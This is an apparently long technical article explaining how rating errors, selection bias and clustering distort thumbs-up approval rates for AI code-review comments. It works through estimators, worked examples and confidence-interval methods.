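Unlike these participants, developers can run code to check an answer. Participants who already knew how to solve a problem judged bare answers correctly 80% of the time. A developer reading a comment on their own code is probably in a similar position to that group, but one reading a comment about an unfamiliar library is closer to the participants who were guessing.

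A thumbs up can also mean "I've seen this". In *More Than React*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) studied emoji reactions to pull request comments on GitHub between 2020 and 2022. On average, 67.2% of the reactions were thumbs up and 0.9% were thumbs down. Someone even gave a thumbs up to a person's apology that a question was "way out of the areas of anything I have knowledge of". These were mostly people reacting to other people, so politeness probably played a larger part than it does with an AI reviewer. But developers who are used to acknowledging messages this way may do the same with AI comments, especially if the tool relies on ordinary emoji reactions instead of its own buttons.

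### Disagreement between developers

A change's author and its reviewer can give opposite ratings to the same comment. Whether the comment's claim is correct doesn't depend on who rates it, so one of the two ratings must be wrong as a measure of correctness.

Developers often want different things from a review. *Are We on the Same Page?* (Alebachew, Ko and Brown, 2025) surveyed 187 contributors to open-source projects and 102 maintainers, who review the contributions. Maintainers cared more about whether a change fits the project's goals, while contributors overestimated the value of novelty. *Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments* (2023), a review of earlier research, reports that developers at one large open-source community rated comments on how the code works as the most important, but were divided about praise, documentation, design discussion and the visual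 layout of code.

Clear instructions reduce disagreement between raters but don't eliminate it. In *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024), two annotators assessed generated review comments using written definitions. They agreed 89% of the time in the first round, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.66, which implies that chance would have produced about 68% agreement. After they discussed the conflicts and refined the guidelines, agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.82 in the second round.

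A thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives a team much less information than a conversation, and even a whole conversation can leave it unclear what the developer meant. Cirisci and colleagues had pairs of experts sort 100 CodeGuru threads by the developers' reaction, with separate labels for "Tool is wrong" and for accepting the finding but rejecting the fix. The experts chose the same label for 78 threads, most of them easy cases in which the developers had accepted everything. In the 47 threads outside that group, the experts agreed on 29, or 62%.

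Matching ratings aren't always independent, either. In the *Level Up!* survey, 56% of developers said they dismiss or flag inaccurate AI comments, and 51% said they endorse accurate ones. A code author who sees a colleague's endorsement before rating the same comment may just be following it.

### From correctness to approval rate

Two numbers summarise all these errors. Sensitivity (Se) is the chance that a correct comment, once rated, gets a thumbs up. Specificity (Sp) is the chance that an incorrect comment, once rated, gets a thumbs down.

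In an invented example, developers rate 400 comments, of which 300 are correct. Sensitivity is 0.85 and specificity is 0.70. The correct comments receive 0.85 × 300 = 255 thumbs up, and the incorrect ones receive 0.30 × 100 = 30. The approval rate is 285/400, or 71%, although 75% of the comments are correct. If p is the true share of correct comments and q is the approval rate, the same calculation in general is:

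q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p

With these error rates, approval can only range from 30%, when every comment is wrong, to 85%, when every comment is right. The two kinds of error cancel out when two-thirds of the comments are correct, so the approval rate is also two-thirds. A team that checked its ratings at that point would find that they matched and might decide to trust them. If the AI reviewer later improved until 90% of its comments were correct, the approval rate would be only 79.5%.

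Solving for p turns an approval rate back into an estimate of correctness:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Applied to the example, it gives (0.7125 + 0.70 − 1)/0.55 = 0.75, which is the true share.

### When the correction breaks down

If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero. Correct and incorrect comments are then equally likely to get a thumbs up, so the ratings contain no information about correctness.

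If sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1, the approval rate falls as accuracy rises. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people agreed with 67.2% of a model's correct answers and 78.2% of its incorrect ones. Sensitivity was therefore 0.672 and specificity 0.218, for a total of 0.89. The researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so ratings of ordinary review comments shouldn't usually behave like this, though ratings of comments about subtle bugs that fool most developers might.

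A total only slightly above 1 still makes the estimate unreliable, because dividing by a small denominator magnifies errors. With a denominator of 0.55, a 1-point error in the approval rate shifts the estimate by 1.8 points. For GLM-5.3's verdicts in *CRJudgeBench*, the denominator is only about 0.2, so the same error shifts the estimate by about 5 points.

The estimate can also be above 100% or below 0%. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.70, an approval rate of 88% implies that 105% of comments are correct. Either chance raised the approval rate in this batch, or the assumed error rates are wrong for it. Reporting the estimate as 100% would hide the problem.

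Wrong error rates can make an estimate badly wrong but still believable. If the team in the example assumed a sensitivity of 0.80 instead of 0.85, it would estimate that 82.5% of comments were correct instead of 75%. A mistake about specificity matters less here because only a quarter of the comments are incorrect. Assuming a specificity of 0.60 instead of 0.70 would give an estimate of 69%.

Error rates also depend on the kinds of comment being rated. Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers approve of 95% of correct bug reports but only 60% of correct style comments. If 70% of the correct comments are bug reports and the rest are style comments, overall sensitivity is 0.845. If a new version of the AI reviewer posts equal numbers of correct bug reports and correct style comments, sensitivity drops to 0.775, even though developers rate each kind as they did before. If 75% of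 the new version's comments are correct and specificity is still 0.70, a team using the old sensitivity would estimate that only 65% are correct.

Finally, the formula describes only comments that somebody rated. It can't correct for who chooses to rate.

### Comparing two models

If two models' comments have the same sensitivity and specificity, the constant part of the formula cancels when one approval rate is subtracted from the other:

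difference in approval = (Se + Sp − 1) × difference in correctness

With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.70, the multiplier is 0.55, so a true gap of 5 points between the models appears as 2.75 points. In the earlier hypothetical batch, where developers approved 70% of correct comments and 60% of incorrect ones, the multiplier is 0.1, and the same gap would appear as 0.5 points. The better model would still be ahead on average, but normal week-to-week variation could easily hide its lead.

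Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can put the worse model in front. In this invented comparison, model B makes more mistakes than model A but writes more persuasively:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct comments | 300 of 400 (75%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs up on correct comments | 255 | 252 |
| Thumbs up on incorrect comments | 30 | 60 |
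| Approval rate | 71% | 78% |

Model B loses 2.75 points of approval by being less accurate but gains 9.5 points by being more persuasive. About two-thirds of that gain comes from incorrect comments that developers believed. A much smaller difference in persuasiveness would hide the gap in accuracy. If both models had a sensitivity of 0.85, their approval rates would be equal once model B's specificity fell to about 0.61.

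Applying model A's error rates to both models would increase model B's false lead from 7 points to 12. Model B's corrected score would be (0.78 + 0.70 − 1)/0.55, or 87%, against 75% for model A. A team comparing models therefore needs error rates for each one, and rates measured on last year's model may not apply to a new model that writes differently.

Something like this reversal seems to have happened at Ubisoft. Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, tested a tool at Ubisoft and Mozilla that suggested comments to human reviewers, who could publish or ignore each one. One version gave the model extra code from the project, and the other gave it examples of past comments on similar changes. At Ubisoft, reviewers published more of the suggestions from the version with examples (8.9%, compared with 5.3% for the other), but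 they also marked more of them as incorrect (about 23%, compared with 8%). Olewicki and colleagues suspect that the examples led the model to write comments that looked more like the ones reviewers usually publish.

The Ubisoft result is only suggestive, because different reviewers used the two versions and they left about a third of the suggestions without a verdict. At Mozilla, reviewers had to judge every suggestion, and they marked almost the same share incorrect for both versions (33% and 34%).

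### Better buttons

The team could see the difference at Ubisoft only because the tool asked reviewers why they had ignored a suggestion. At Mozilla, reviewers published 34 suggestions and ignored 384, not counting 8 they were unsure about. Of the 384 they ignored, they called 142 incorrect and 151 trivial, marked 62 as useful tips, and found some other fault with 29. Counting every ignored suggestion as incorrect would put the tool's error rate above 90%.

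The simplest improvement is to replace the thumbs-down button with two buttons, "Wrong" and "Not worth fixing". To measure correctness, the team would then count only "Wrong" as a negative rating. In the example of 400 comments, developers gave a thumbs down to 45 correct ones. If they chose "Not worth fixing" for 30 of those, sensitivity would rise from 0.85 to 0.95, and a 5-point gap between models would appear as 3.25 points instead of 2.75.

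Separate "Wrong" and "Not worth fixing" buttons do little to raise specificity. A developer who believes a false comment has no reason to click "Wrong". Specificity could even fall if busy developers used "Not worth fixing" to dismiss false comments they hadn't checked. The "Wrong" button's label should refer to the claim, as in "This claim is wrong", so that developers don't use it to complain about a bad fix or an annoying tone.

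A short menu of reasons can cover the remaining cases. One option, based on the labels in the CodeGuru study, could be for a real problem with an unsuitable fix. An "I'm not sure" option, which Mozilla and Ubisoft reviewers had, saves people from guessing. The menu needn't take long to use, as Ubisoft reviewers spent a median of 16 seconds on a suggestion they didn't publish. An optional text box can record reasons that the menu doesn't list.

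Most tools that ask for a reason ask only after a negative response, so mistaken thumbs up go unexplained. To help explain them, tools could ask a few of the developers who click thumbs up whether they checked the claim, agreed without checking, or were only acknowledging it.

### Repeated ratings

A team can measure how noisy its ratings are by asking a second developer to rate a sample of the same comments. If the two developers have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently, they should disagree this often:

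disagreement = 2 × [p × Se × (1 − Se) + (1 − p) × Sp × (1 − Sp)]

The developers would agree on 70% of comments from model A above and 72% of comments from model B, even though model B's false comments fool half the developers. Agreement therefore measures consistency and can't replace a check on correctness.

Taking the majority of three ratings removes some of the noise. For model A, sensitivity would rise from 0.85 to 0.94 and specificity from 0.70 to 0.78. A 5-point gap between two models with those error rates would then appear as 3.6 points. For model B, sensitivity would rise to 0.97, but specificity would stay at 0.50, because majority voting only raises specificity that starts above 0.50 and lowers it if it starts below. The approval rates would be 76% for model A and 83% for model B, so model B would still rank higher despite being correct less often.

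The extra raters shouldn't see the first rating or any argument for it. After the experts in the CodeGuru study had settled on their labels, Cirisci and colleagues showed them the reasoning of a language model, Claude 2.1, for the 43 threads where it had chosen a different label. The experts were willing to change their minds on 31 of them. When the researchers gave the model the experts' labels, it changed its answer on 3. Cirisci and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often interpreted the threads better than the experts did. They may be right, but a fluent explanation could also have persuaded the experts, and the study had no independent answer key to show whose labels were correct.

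If raters need help understanding a comment, results from Palod and colleagues suggest showing them the case for and against it. Participants who saw both sides accepted 46.9% of incorrect answers, the lowest rate, compared with 54.2% for those who saw no explanation. The study had so few participants that this difference could be due to chance, so a team should test the format on comments it already knows to be correct or incorrect before relying on it.

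## Which comments and developers get counted

The approval rate could be misleading even if developers never made a mistake when rating. At Google and Uber, developers leave about nine in ten comments unrated, and the rest are not a random sample. If rated comments differ from unrated ones, the approval rate has selection bias.

### From finding to rating

After the model finds a possible problem in the code, four things can keep it out of the approval rate.

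| What happens to the finding | Likely effect on the approval rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The system suppresses it before posting | Up | Measured at Google |
| The team has muted the AI reviewer | Up | Conjecture |
| The developer never reads the comment | Probably up | Conjecture, based on a developer's complaint |
| The developer reads it but doesn't click | Up or down | Partial evidence in both directions |

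Suppressing comments raised the approval rate from 54% to 66% when Google removed 17 guideline links. AutoCommenter also drops comments on lines that the author hasn't changed, because developers rarely act on them. Vijayvergiya and colleagues report that without this rule, 80% of its comments would have been on unchanged lines. Many of those comments may have been correct. The approval rate therefore reflects both the model and its filters, which is fine for monitoring the tool but can distort comparisons between models. Google's single confidence threshold affected Python comments disproportionately, because the model's confidence scores were distributed differently for Python. A threshold tuned for one model could likewise hide far more of another model's comments.

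A team that mutes the tool also stops rating its comments. Roy Choudhary and colleagues write that engineers start to ignore an AI reviewer after many false positives, though they give no figures. In a hypothetical example, two teams each rate 100 comments a week, and one approves of 85% while the other approves of 55%. The overall approval rate is 70%. If the less satisfied team mutes the tool, the rate rises to 85% although the comments haven't changed.

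Developers may also stop reading partway through a review. A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) complained that every fix triggers a new review, and that the later comments "often become redundant and unhelpful". Such developers probably skip the later comments, so most ratings would come from the earlier, better ones.

A comment that a developer reads but doesn't rate could be good or bad. Vijayvergiya and colleagues estimate that developers fixed the problem in about 40% of AutoCommenter's comments but rated only about 10%, so at least about 30% led to a fix without being rated. Developers may also often be dissatisfied without recording it. Cynthia and colleagues found 15,652 AI comments on GitHub that nobody had marked as resolved, and only 1,056 of them had received a reply.

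The approval rate also depends on the type of feedback counted. Lin and colleagues found that 56.3% of developers' replies to CodeRabbit rejected the comment and 36.4% accepted it. By contrast, *Emotional Contagion in Code* (2025) describes 957 GitHub discussions that quickly attracted at least five emoji reactions, 91% of them positive. Many of these discussions were about new features or first contributions, so they aren't a fair comparison. Still, developers who disagree with a comment have more reason to write a reply than those who agree, who can just fix the code. If a team counts both clicks and replies, its approval rate could fall just because more developers start replying.

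### The selection formula

Suppose an AI reviewer posts 1,000 comments, of which 750 are useful. Developers rate 100 of them and always give useful comments a thumbs up and the others a thumbs down. The approval rate still depends on which comments they choose to rate:

| | Useful comments rated | Other comments rated | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely to rate bad comments | 8% of 750 = 60 | 16% of 250 = 40 | 60% |
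| Equally likely to rate both | 10% of 750 = 75 | 10% of 250 = 25 | 75% |
| More likely to rate good comments | 12% of 750 = 90 | 4% of 250 = 10 | 90% |

The feedback rate is 10% in every row, so it gives no clue about which row applies. In general, if p is the share of comments that are useful, u is the chance that a useful comment gets a rating and v is the chance that any other comment does, the approval rate q is:

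q = (p × u) / (p × u + (1 − p) × v)

The formula is easier to use with odds, the number of useful comments for each one that isn't:

q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × (u / v)

Here the true odds that a comment is useful are 3 to 1. If useful comments are half as likely as other comments to get a rating, the odds among rated comments fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60% useful. If they are three times as likely, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. The bias depends only on the ratio u/v, so a team that doubles both u and v by making the buttons larger gets the same biased result.

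If developers rate useful comments less often than unhelpful ones, this does less harm to comparisons between models when the ratio is the same for each model. Suppose developers are half as likely to rate a useful comment as an unhelpful one. Two models whose comments are 75% and 80% useful would then have approval rates of 60% and 67%, so the better model would still lead. But the ratio might differ between models. Perhaps the better model sounds more certain, and developers feel a stronger need to object when it is wrong. If they were only one-third as likely to rate its useful comments as its unhelpful ones, its approval rate would be 57%, and the worse model would appear to be ahead.

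Rating errors add to these effects. Suppose now that 75% of comments are correct, and that developers rate with the earlier sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.70. The approval rates in the first and last rows would then be 63% and 79.5% instead of 60% and 90%.

### Worst-case bounds

If a team assumes nothing about the unrated comments, it can conclude very little. Suppose developers rate 10% of comments and approve of 75% of those, so that 7.5% of all comments have a thumbs up. If developers would have rejected every unrated comment, the share they approve of would be 7.5%. If they would have approved of every unrated comment, it would be 97.5%. With f as the feedback rate:

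lowest share = f × q

highest share = f × q + (1 − f)

The gap between the bounds is 1 − f, where f is the feedback rate, so here it is 90 points however many comments the AI reviewer posts. With a feedback rate of 50% and the same approval rate, the range would still be 37.5% to 87.5%.

The true share of useful comments is unlikely to be near either extreme, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about the unrated comments, which others can dispute if it is stated. For example, if a team assumes that between 50% and 90% of the unrated comments are useful, the share for all comments would be between 52.5% and 88.5%.

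### Why thousands of ratings can be worth eight

A large number of ratings doesn't solve the problem. Developers give feedback on about 2,500 of Uber's comments each week. With that many ratings and an approval rate of 60%, a standard 95% confidence interval would be roughly 58% to 62%. If the true share were 75%, as in the example above, the top of the interval would be 13 points too low.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact equation for this kind of error. Applied to comments, it is:

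q − p = ρ × √[(1 − f)/f] × √[p(1 − p)]

The Greek letter ρ (rho) is the correlation, across all posted comments, between being useful and getting a rating. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. Random selection keeps it very close to zero. The second term depends on how much of the population the data cover, and the third on how much comments vary in usefulness. For the example with 60% approval, the equation gives:

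−0.115 × 3 × 0.433 = −0.15

A correlation of −0.115 would usually count as weak, but it produces an error of 15 points.

Meng then asks how large a random sample would have to be to do equally well. The average squared error of a random sample of n comments is about p(1 − p)/n. Setting this equal to the squared error of the biased approval rate gives:

n = p(1 − p)/(q − p)² = 0.1875/0.0225 ≈ 8

If the approval rate is off by 15 points, 2,500 self-selected ratings would be about as accurate as 8 random ones. The same is true if the approval rate is 90%, which is also off by that much. If the bias were 5 points, the ratings would be about as accurate as 75 random ones.

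Meng writes that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If the AI reviewer posted ten times as many comments and developers rated them at the same rates, the ratings would still be only as informative as 8 random ones, but the confidence interval would shrink around the wrong figure and make it look more trustworthy.

His main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Survey data suggest a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of 400.

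A team can't calculate ρ from its ratings alone, because it doesn't know how useful the unrated comments are. The equation also assumes that the recorded ratings are accurate, so mistaken ratings are a separate problem from bias in which comments get rated.

### Evidence from surveys

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, whose answers could be checked against official counts. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examines a survey of Facebook users that received about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021, the survey overestimated the share of US adults with at least one dose by 17 points, while a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by about 4 points. In April, a week of responses to the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random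 sample of fewer than 10 people.

The Facebook survey's estimates also rose faster than actual vaccination, because its error was only a few points in January and grew later. Its ranking of US states correlated poorly with the official ranking in March (0.31) but much better by May (0.78). Biased data can therefore sometimes rank things fairly well, but a team can't tell when without an independent check.

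*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, argues that the survey's purpose was to detect rapid changes, such as a local rise in symptoms, and that Meng's correlation doesn't show whether a survey can do that. The objection is fair, because a team can still use an approval rate that is always 15 points too low to spot a sudden drop. But it is risky to assume that the bias is constant, as the vaccination figures show.

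Meng's equation applies to code review as well as to surveys. The Facebook survey reached only about one adult in a thousand each week, so even a tiny correlation caused a large error. If developers rated 10% of comments and 75% of comments were useful, a correlation of −0.005 would change the approval rate by less than 1 point. But the correlation could easily be larger in code review, because developers often click in reaction to a particular comment, while people answer a health survey for many reasons.

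Online reviews and recommender systems have another form of selection, because people choose what to buy or watch and tend to avoid things they expect to dislike. This should be a smaller problem in code review, since developers don't choose which comments the AI reviewer posts. It could still matter if they volunteer to try the tool or decide which comments to read.

### Which developers rate

Early ratings often come from volunteers, who may be generous because they wanted the tool or strict because they want to improve it. About 3,000 Google developers signed up to try AutoCommenter in July 2022, and within days they had reported many problems, often about one outdated rule on Python imports. The 54% approval rate during that period suggests that they weren't especially generous, but the tool changed too much afterwards for a fair comparison with other developers.

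In July 2023, Google switched the tool on for about half of its developers, chosen at random. The developers who received comments were therefore a representative group, but they still chose whether to rate those comments. Uber introduced its tool one team at a time, and its 75% usefulness figure comes from engineers "who interact with the tool".

Experienced developers may have more influence on the feedback. Cynthia and colleagues classed the most active fifth of developers in each project as core developers, based on the pull requests they had written or reviewed. Core developers made up 38% of those in the study but wrote 431 of the 655 replies that authors left on unresolved comments. This may be partly because they submit more code and so receive more comments.

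*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* found that review comments were less likely to be addressed when the code's author was an experienced contributor. The study measured code changes rather than ratings, so it didn't test whether experienced contributors also give more thumbs down. If they do, an approval rate based mainly on their ratings would be too low for the company as a whole.

A few very active raters can have a similar effect. Suppose 250 developers each rate two comments and approve of 80% overall, while another 10 developers each rate 50 comments and approve of half. The approval rate is then 650 out of 1,000, or 65%, which is 15 points lower than it would be without those 10 developers, who make up only 4% of the raters. A team can check for this by counting ratings per developer.

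### When coding agents receive the comments

Developers increasingly use coding agents, AI systems that write and edit code with little supervision. An agent can read a review comment and change the code before any person sees the comment. In their 2026 talk, Bond and Ketkar said that Uber had relied on human feedback to tune its reviewer's prompts, and they raised concerns about losing that feedback. They didn't report how many ratings Uber had lost.

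A fix by an agent is a poor substitute for a developer's thumbs up. Bond said that agents will readily work through 100 minor complaints that would frustrate an engineer. Agents may also act on a mistaken comment, ask for another review and then have to undo the change.

The loss of human raters could also change which comments people see. In another invented example, an AI reviewer posts 1,000 comments a week, and 750 are useful. Agents deal with 600 of the simpler comments, of which 540 are useful. People see the other 400, of which 210 are useful. If people rate 10% of what they see, the number of ratings falls from 100 to 40. The expected approval rate drops from 75% to 52.5% because people now see only the harder cases, even though the AI reviewer hasn't got worse.

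People are still involved in AI code review. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Although 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the agents' own code, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags.

The people who remain may be less able to judge the comments. In the same survey, 58% of respondents said that developers reviewing AI-generated code understand its intent but not every detail. Developers know code less well when an agent wrote it, so their ratings have less of an advantage over an outside judge's.

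A team could let agents rate comments too, but those ratings would be models' verdicts instead of developers' opinions. The team should store them separately, so that a rise in their number doesn't look like a change in what developers think.

### Asking about a random sample

The most direct remedy is for the system to select some comments at random when it posts them, before anyone has reacted, and ask developers to rate those. If Uber asked about 200 of its 25,000 weekly comments and everyone answered, the margin of error would be about 6 points. That is wider than the 2-point margin for 2,500 voluntary ratings, but the result wouldn't depend on who chose to rate. Uber has thousands of engineers, so each would get only a few requests a year.

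Some people won't answer. If 120 of the 200 do, and 90 of them approve, the worst-case bounds are 45% and 85%. That range is still wide, but much narrower than 7.5% to 97.5%.

The team can narrow it further by following up. It might pick 40 of the 80 unanswered requests at random and contact those developers personally. If all 40 reply and 22 approve, the estimate for the whole sample is:

0.60 × 75% + 0.40 × 55% = 67%

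The original answers get 60% of the weight because 120 of the 200 people gave one, and the follow-up answers represent the other 40%. If 10 of the 40 people in the follow-up still don't reply, they represent a tenth of the whole sample, so the bounds are 10 points apart. Following up persistently with a small group is better than sending everyone another automatic reminder, which would probably reach the same willing people again.

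Developers who must answer a random request for a rating may guess, and those who answer late rely on memory of code that may have changed. The requests also don't correct mistaken ratings or cover comments that the system never posted. They can cover comments that agents handled, as long as the team asks a person to look at those comments. Checking a random sample of comments for correctness, including unrated ones, is a separate task that takes more work.

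### Weights and caps

A team can also try to correct the ratings it already has by giving more weight to those on comments that were less likely to be rated. It estimates each comment's chance of being rated from information such as the team, the type of comment and the size of the pull request, then weights each rating by 1 divided by that chance.

In this invented example, two teams each receive 1,000 comments:

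| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments rated | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| Thumbs up | 45 (90%) | 120 (60%) |
| Weight per rating | 20 | 5 |
| Weighted thumbs up | 900 | 600 |

Without weights, the approval rate is 165/250, or 66%. With them it is 1,500/2,000, or 75%, because each team now counts equally.

Unequal weights make the result less precise. The standard measure is Leslie Kish's effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 2,000²/25,000, or 160, so the 250 ratings are about as precise as 160 equally weighted ones. Kish's measure is different from Meng's effective sample size. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that Kish's doesn't account for any selection bias that remains after weighting.

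Some bias usually remains after weighting, because the weights work only if rated and unrated comments within each group are equally useful. If developers on both teams are twice as likely to rate a bad comment as a good one, weighting by team won't correct that. Bradley and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau's survey overestimated vaccination by 14 points in May 2021, even after weighting by education, race, age and several other characteristics. The small panel was more accurate and needed much less adjustment. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports a lasting bias in a 2024 US election poll, even though the pollsters had used matching to make the sample resemble the population.

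Very large weights are a problem too. If a comment had a 1% chance of being rated, its rating counts as 100 comments. Weighting also can't represent a team that has muted the tool, because that team has no ratings to weight.

Capping the number of ratings counted per developer limits the influence of the most active raters. In the earlier example, the team could count at most five ratings from each developer, chosen at random. The 10 most active raters would then contribute about 25 thumbs up from 50 ratings, and the others would still contribute 400 from 500. The approval rate would rise from 65% to 77%.

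The higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate. The active raters may receive more comments because they write more code, in which case a cap gives too little weight to that code. They may also check comments more carefully than their colleagues do. Before choosing a cap, a team should read some of the comments these raters rejected.

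## Confidence intervals for a weekly approval rate

Suppose developers give a thumbs up to 30 of the 40 comments they rate in one week, and to 27 of 40 the next. The approval rate drops from 75% to 67.5%, but a drop of that size can easily happen by chance when the AI reviewer hasn't changed at all. A team can work out how much of the movement chance might explain in five steps:

1. Decide which ratings count and how long to wait for late ones.
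2. Compute the approval rate.
3. Compute a confidence interval around it.
4. Widen the interval if some developers rated several comments.
5. Compare the week with earlier weeks, allowing for the number of comparisons.

### Which ratings count

A comment can get a thumbs up from the code's author and a thumbs down from a reviewer, so the team needs a rule for counting mixed ratings. In a hypothetical week with 100 rated comments, 70 have only thumbs up, 20 have only thumbs down and 10 have both. The approval rate is 80% if the team counts the mixed comments as positive, 70% if it counts them as negative and 78% if it leaves them out. The team can track changes with any of these rules, as long as it doesn't switch between them.

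The simplest rule for late ratings is to assign each rating to the week when the AI reviewer posted the comment, and to stop counting after a fixed delay, such as 14 days. Without a cut-off, recent weeks can look worse than they are. For example, if annoyed developers click quickly and satisfied ones click later, perhaps when they get round to the fix, a week's comments might have 40 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down (67%) three days after the week ends, but 75 and 25 (75%) after 14 days. A team that compared three-day figures with complete ones would then see an 8-point drop every week. A team that needs an early warning can compare three-day figures with other three-day figures.

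Showing the number of ratings next to the rate also helps. Vijayvergiya and colleagues plot Google's monthly count of feedback clicks on the same chart as the useful ratio, so a reader can see that the early months, when the ratio was jumpy, had far fewer clicks.

### What a confidence interval covers

If developers approved of 30 out of 40 comments, the approval rate for those 40 is exactly 75%. The uncertainty is about the underlying rate, which the same AI reviewer would get over a very large number of ratings with the same kinds of developers and code. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly treats benchmark questions as a sample from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions.

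A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the underlying rate 95% of the time. If a team computed one every week for many years, about 19 in 20 of the intervals would contain that week's underlying rate. People often read this as a 95% probability that one particular interval contains the rate, which isn't quite the same.

The interval accounts only for chance variation. It doesn't account for mistaken ratings or selection bias, even with 2,500 ratings a week, which is about as many as Uber collects.

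### The Wilson interval

Most textbooks give this formula for a 95% interval, where q is the approval rate and n is the number of rated comments:

q ± 1.96 × √[q(1 − q)/n]

For 30 out of 40, it gives 62% to 88%. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, is a better choice:

centre = (q + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √[q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 30 thumbs up out of 40, the centre is 72.8% and the margin is 13.0 points, so the interval runs from 60% to 86%. With 1,875 out of 2,500, the centre is 74.96% and the margin is 1.7 points, which is practically the same as the textbook result.

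The two formulas differ in how they estimate the role of chance. The textbook formula calculates the expected spread from the observed rate, which is itself partly luck. Wilson's method instead tries out possible underlying rates, calculates the spread that each one would produce, and keeps those that are within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. (A standard error is the typical size of a chance error.)

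An underlying rate of 88% is just inside the textbook interval. Samples of 40 would usually fall within 10 points of that rate, so a result of 75% would be surprising, and Wilson's method excludes 88%. An underlying rate of 60% would produce results up to 15 points away, which is far enough to reach 75%, so Wilson's method includes 60%, although the textbook formula excludes it.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook interval captures the true rate. With 40 observations and a true rate of 50%, a supposed 95% interval captures the true rate 91.9% of the time, less often than with 17 observations (95.1%). With 100 observations, it captures a true rate of 10.6% in 95.2% of samples, but a true rate of 10.7% in only 91.1%. These jumps occur because the number of thumbs-up ratings must be a whole number. Brown and his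 coauthors recommend Wilson's interval, or a similar one named after Harold Jeffreys, for samples of 40 or fewer.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formulas on simulated benchmark results, with true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At 100 questions, the textbook interval captured the truth 92.5% of the time, while Wilson's stayed close to 95% even for much smaller samples. There is little reason to use the textbook version when the SciPy library for Python computes Wilson's in one line:

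```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

binomtest(30, 40).proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")
# low=0.598, high=0.858
```

A good approximation by hand is to add two thumbs up and two thumbs down and then use the textbook formula. For 30 thumbs up out of 40 ratings, this means using 32 out of 44, which also gives 60% to 86%.

### A week with no thumbs down

The textbook formula fails when every rating is positive. If 40 out of 40 comments get a thumbs up, q(1 − q) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

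When developers reject no comments in a week, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the underlying rejection rate. With n rated comments, the rate is probably below 3/n. For 40 ratings that limit is 7.5%, so the underlying approval rate is probably at least 92.5%. For 12 ratings the limit is 25%.

The 3 comes from finding the highest rejection rate r at which a perfect week still has at least a 5% chance. The chance of n thumbs up in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which equals 5% at r ≈ 2.996/n when n is fairly large. Wilson's interval for 40 out of 40 starts a little lower, at 91%, because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

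### Several ratings from one developer

All these formulas assume that ratings are independent, but ratings by one developer tend to be similar. Some developers are generous, some click only when annoyed, and some work on code that the AI reviewer handles badly. Ratings on one pull request can also be related, since a single mistake about a new file may lead the AI reviewer to post five wrong comments and get five thumbs down. Statisticians call these groups of related ratings clusters.

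The within-developer correlation, ρ, measures how strong the resemblance is. At 0, two ratings by one developer are no more alike than two by different developers. At 1, each developer always gives the same rating. If the approval rate is 75%, two ratings by different developers match 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). With a correlation of 0.2, two ratings by the same developer match 70% of the time. A team can also work backwards from its own records:

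ρ = (match rate within developers − match rate between developers) / (1 − match rate between developers)

Here that is (0.70 − 0.625)/0.375, or 0.2. If each developer gives m ratings, the effective sample size is:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The bottom half of the fraction is the design effect. With 5 ratings per developer and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so 2,500 ratings count as about 1,390. The margin grows by the square root of 1.8, from 1.7 points to 2.3. Other correlations give these results:

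| Within-developer correlation | Effective sample size | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 1.7 points |
| 0.05 | 2,083 | 1.9 points |
| 0.2 | 1,389 | 2.3 points |
| 0.5 | 833 | 2.9 points |
| 1 | 500 | 3.8 points |

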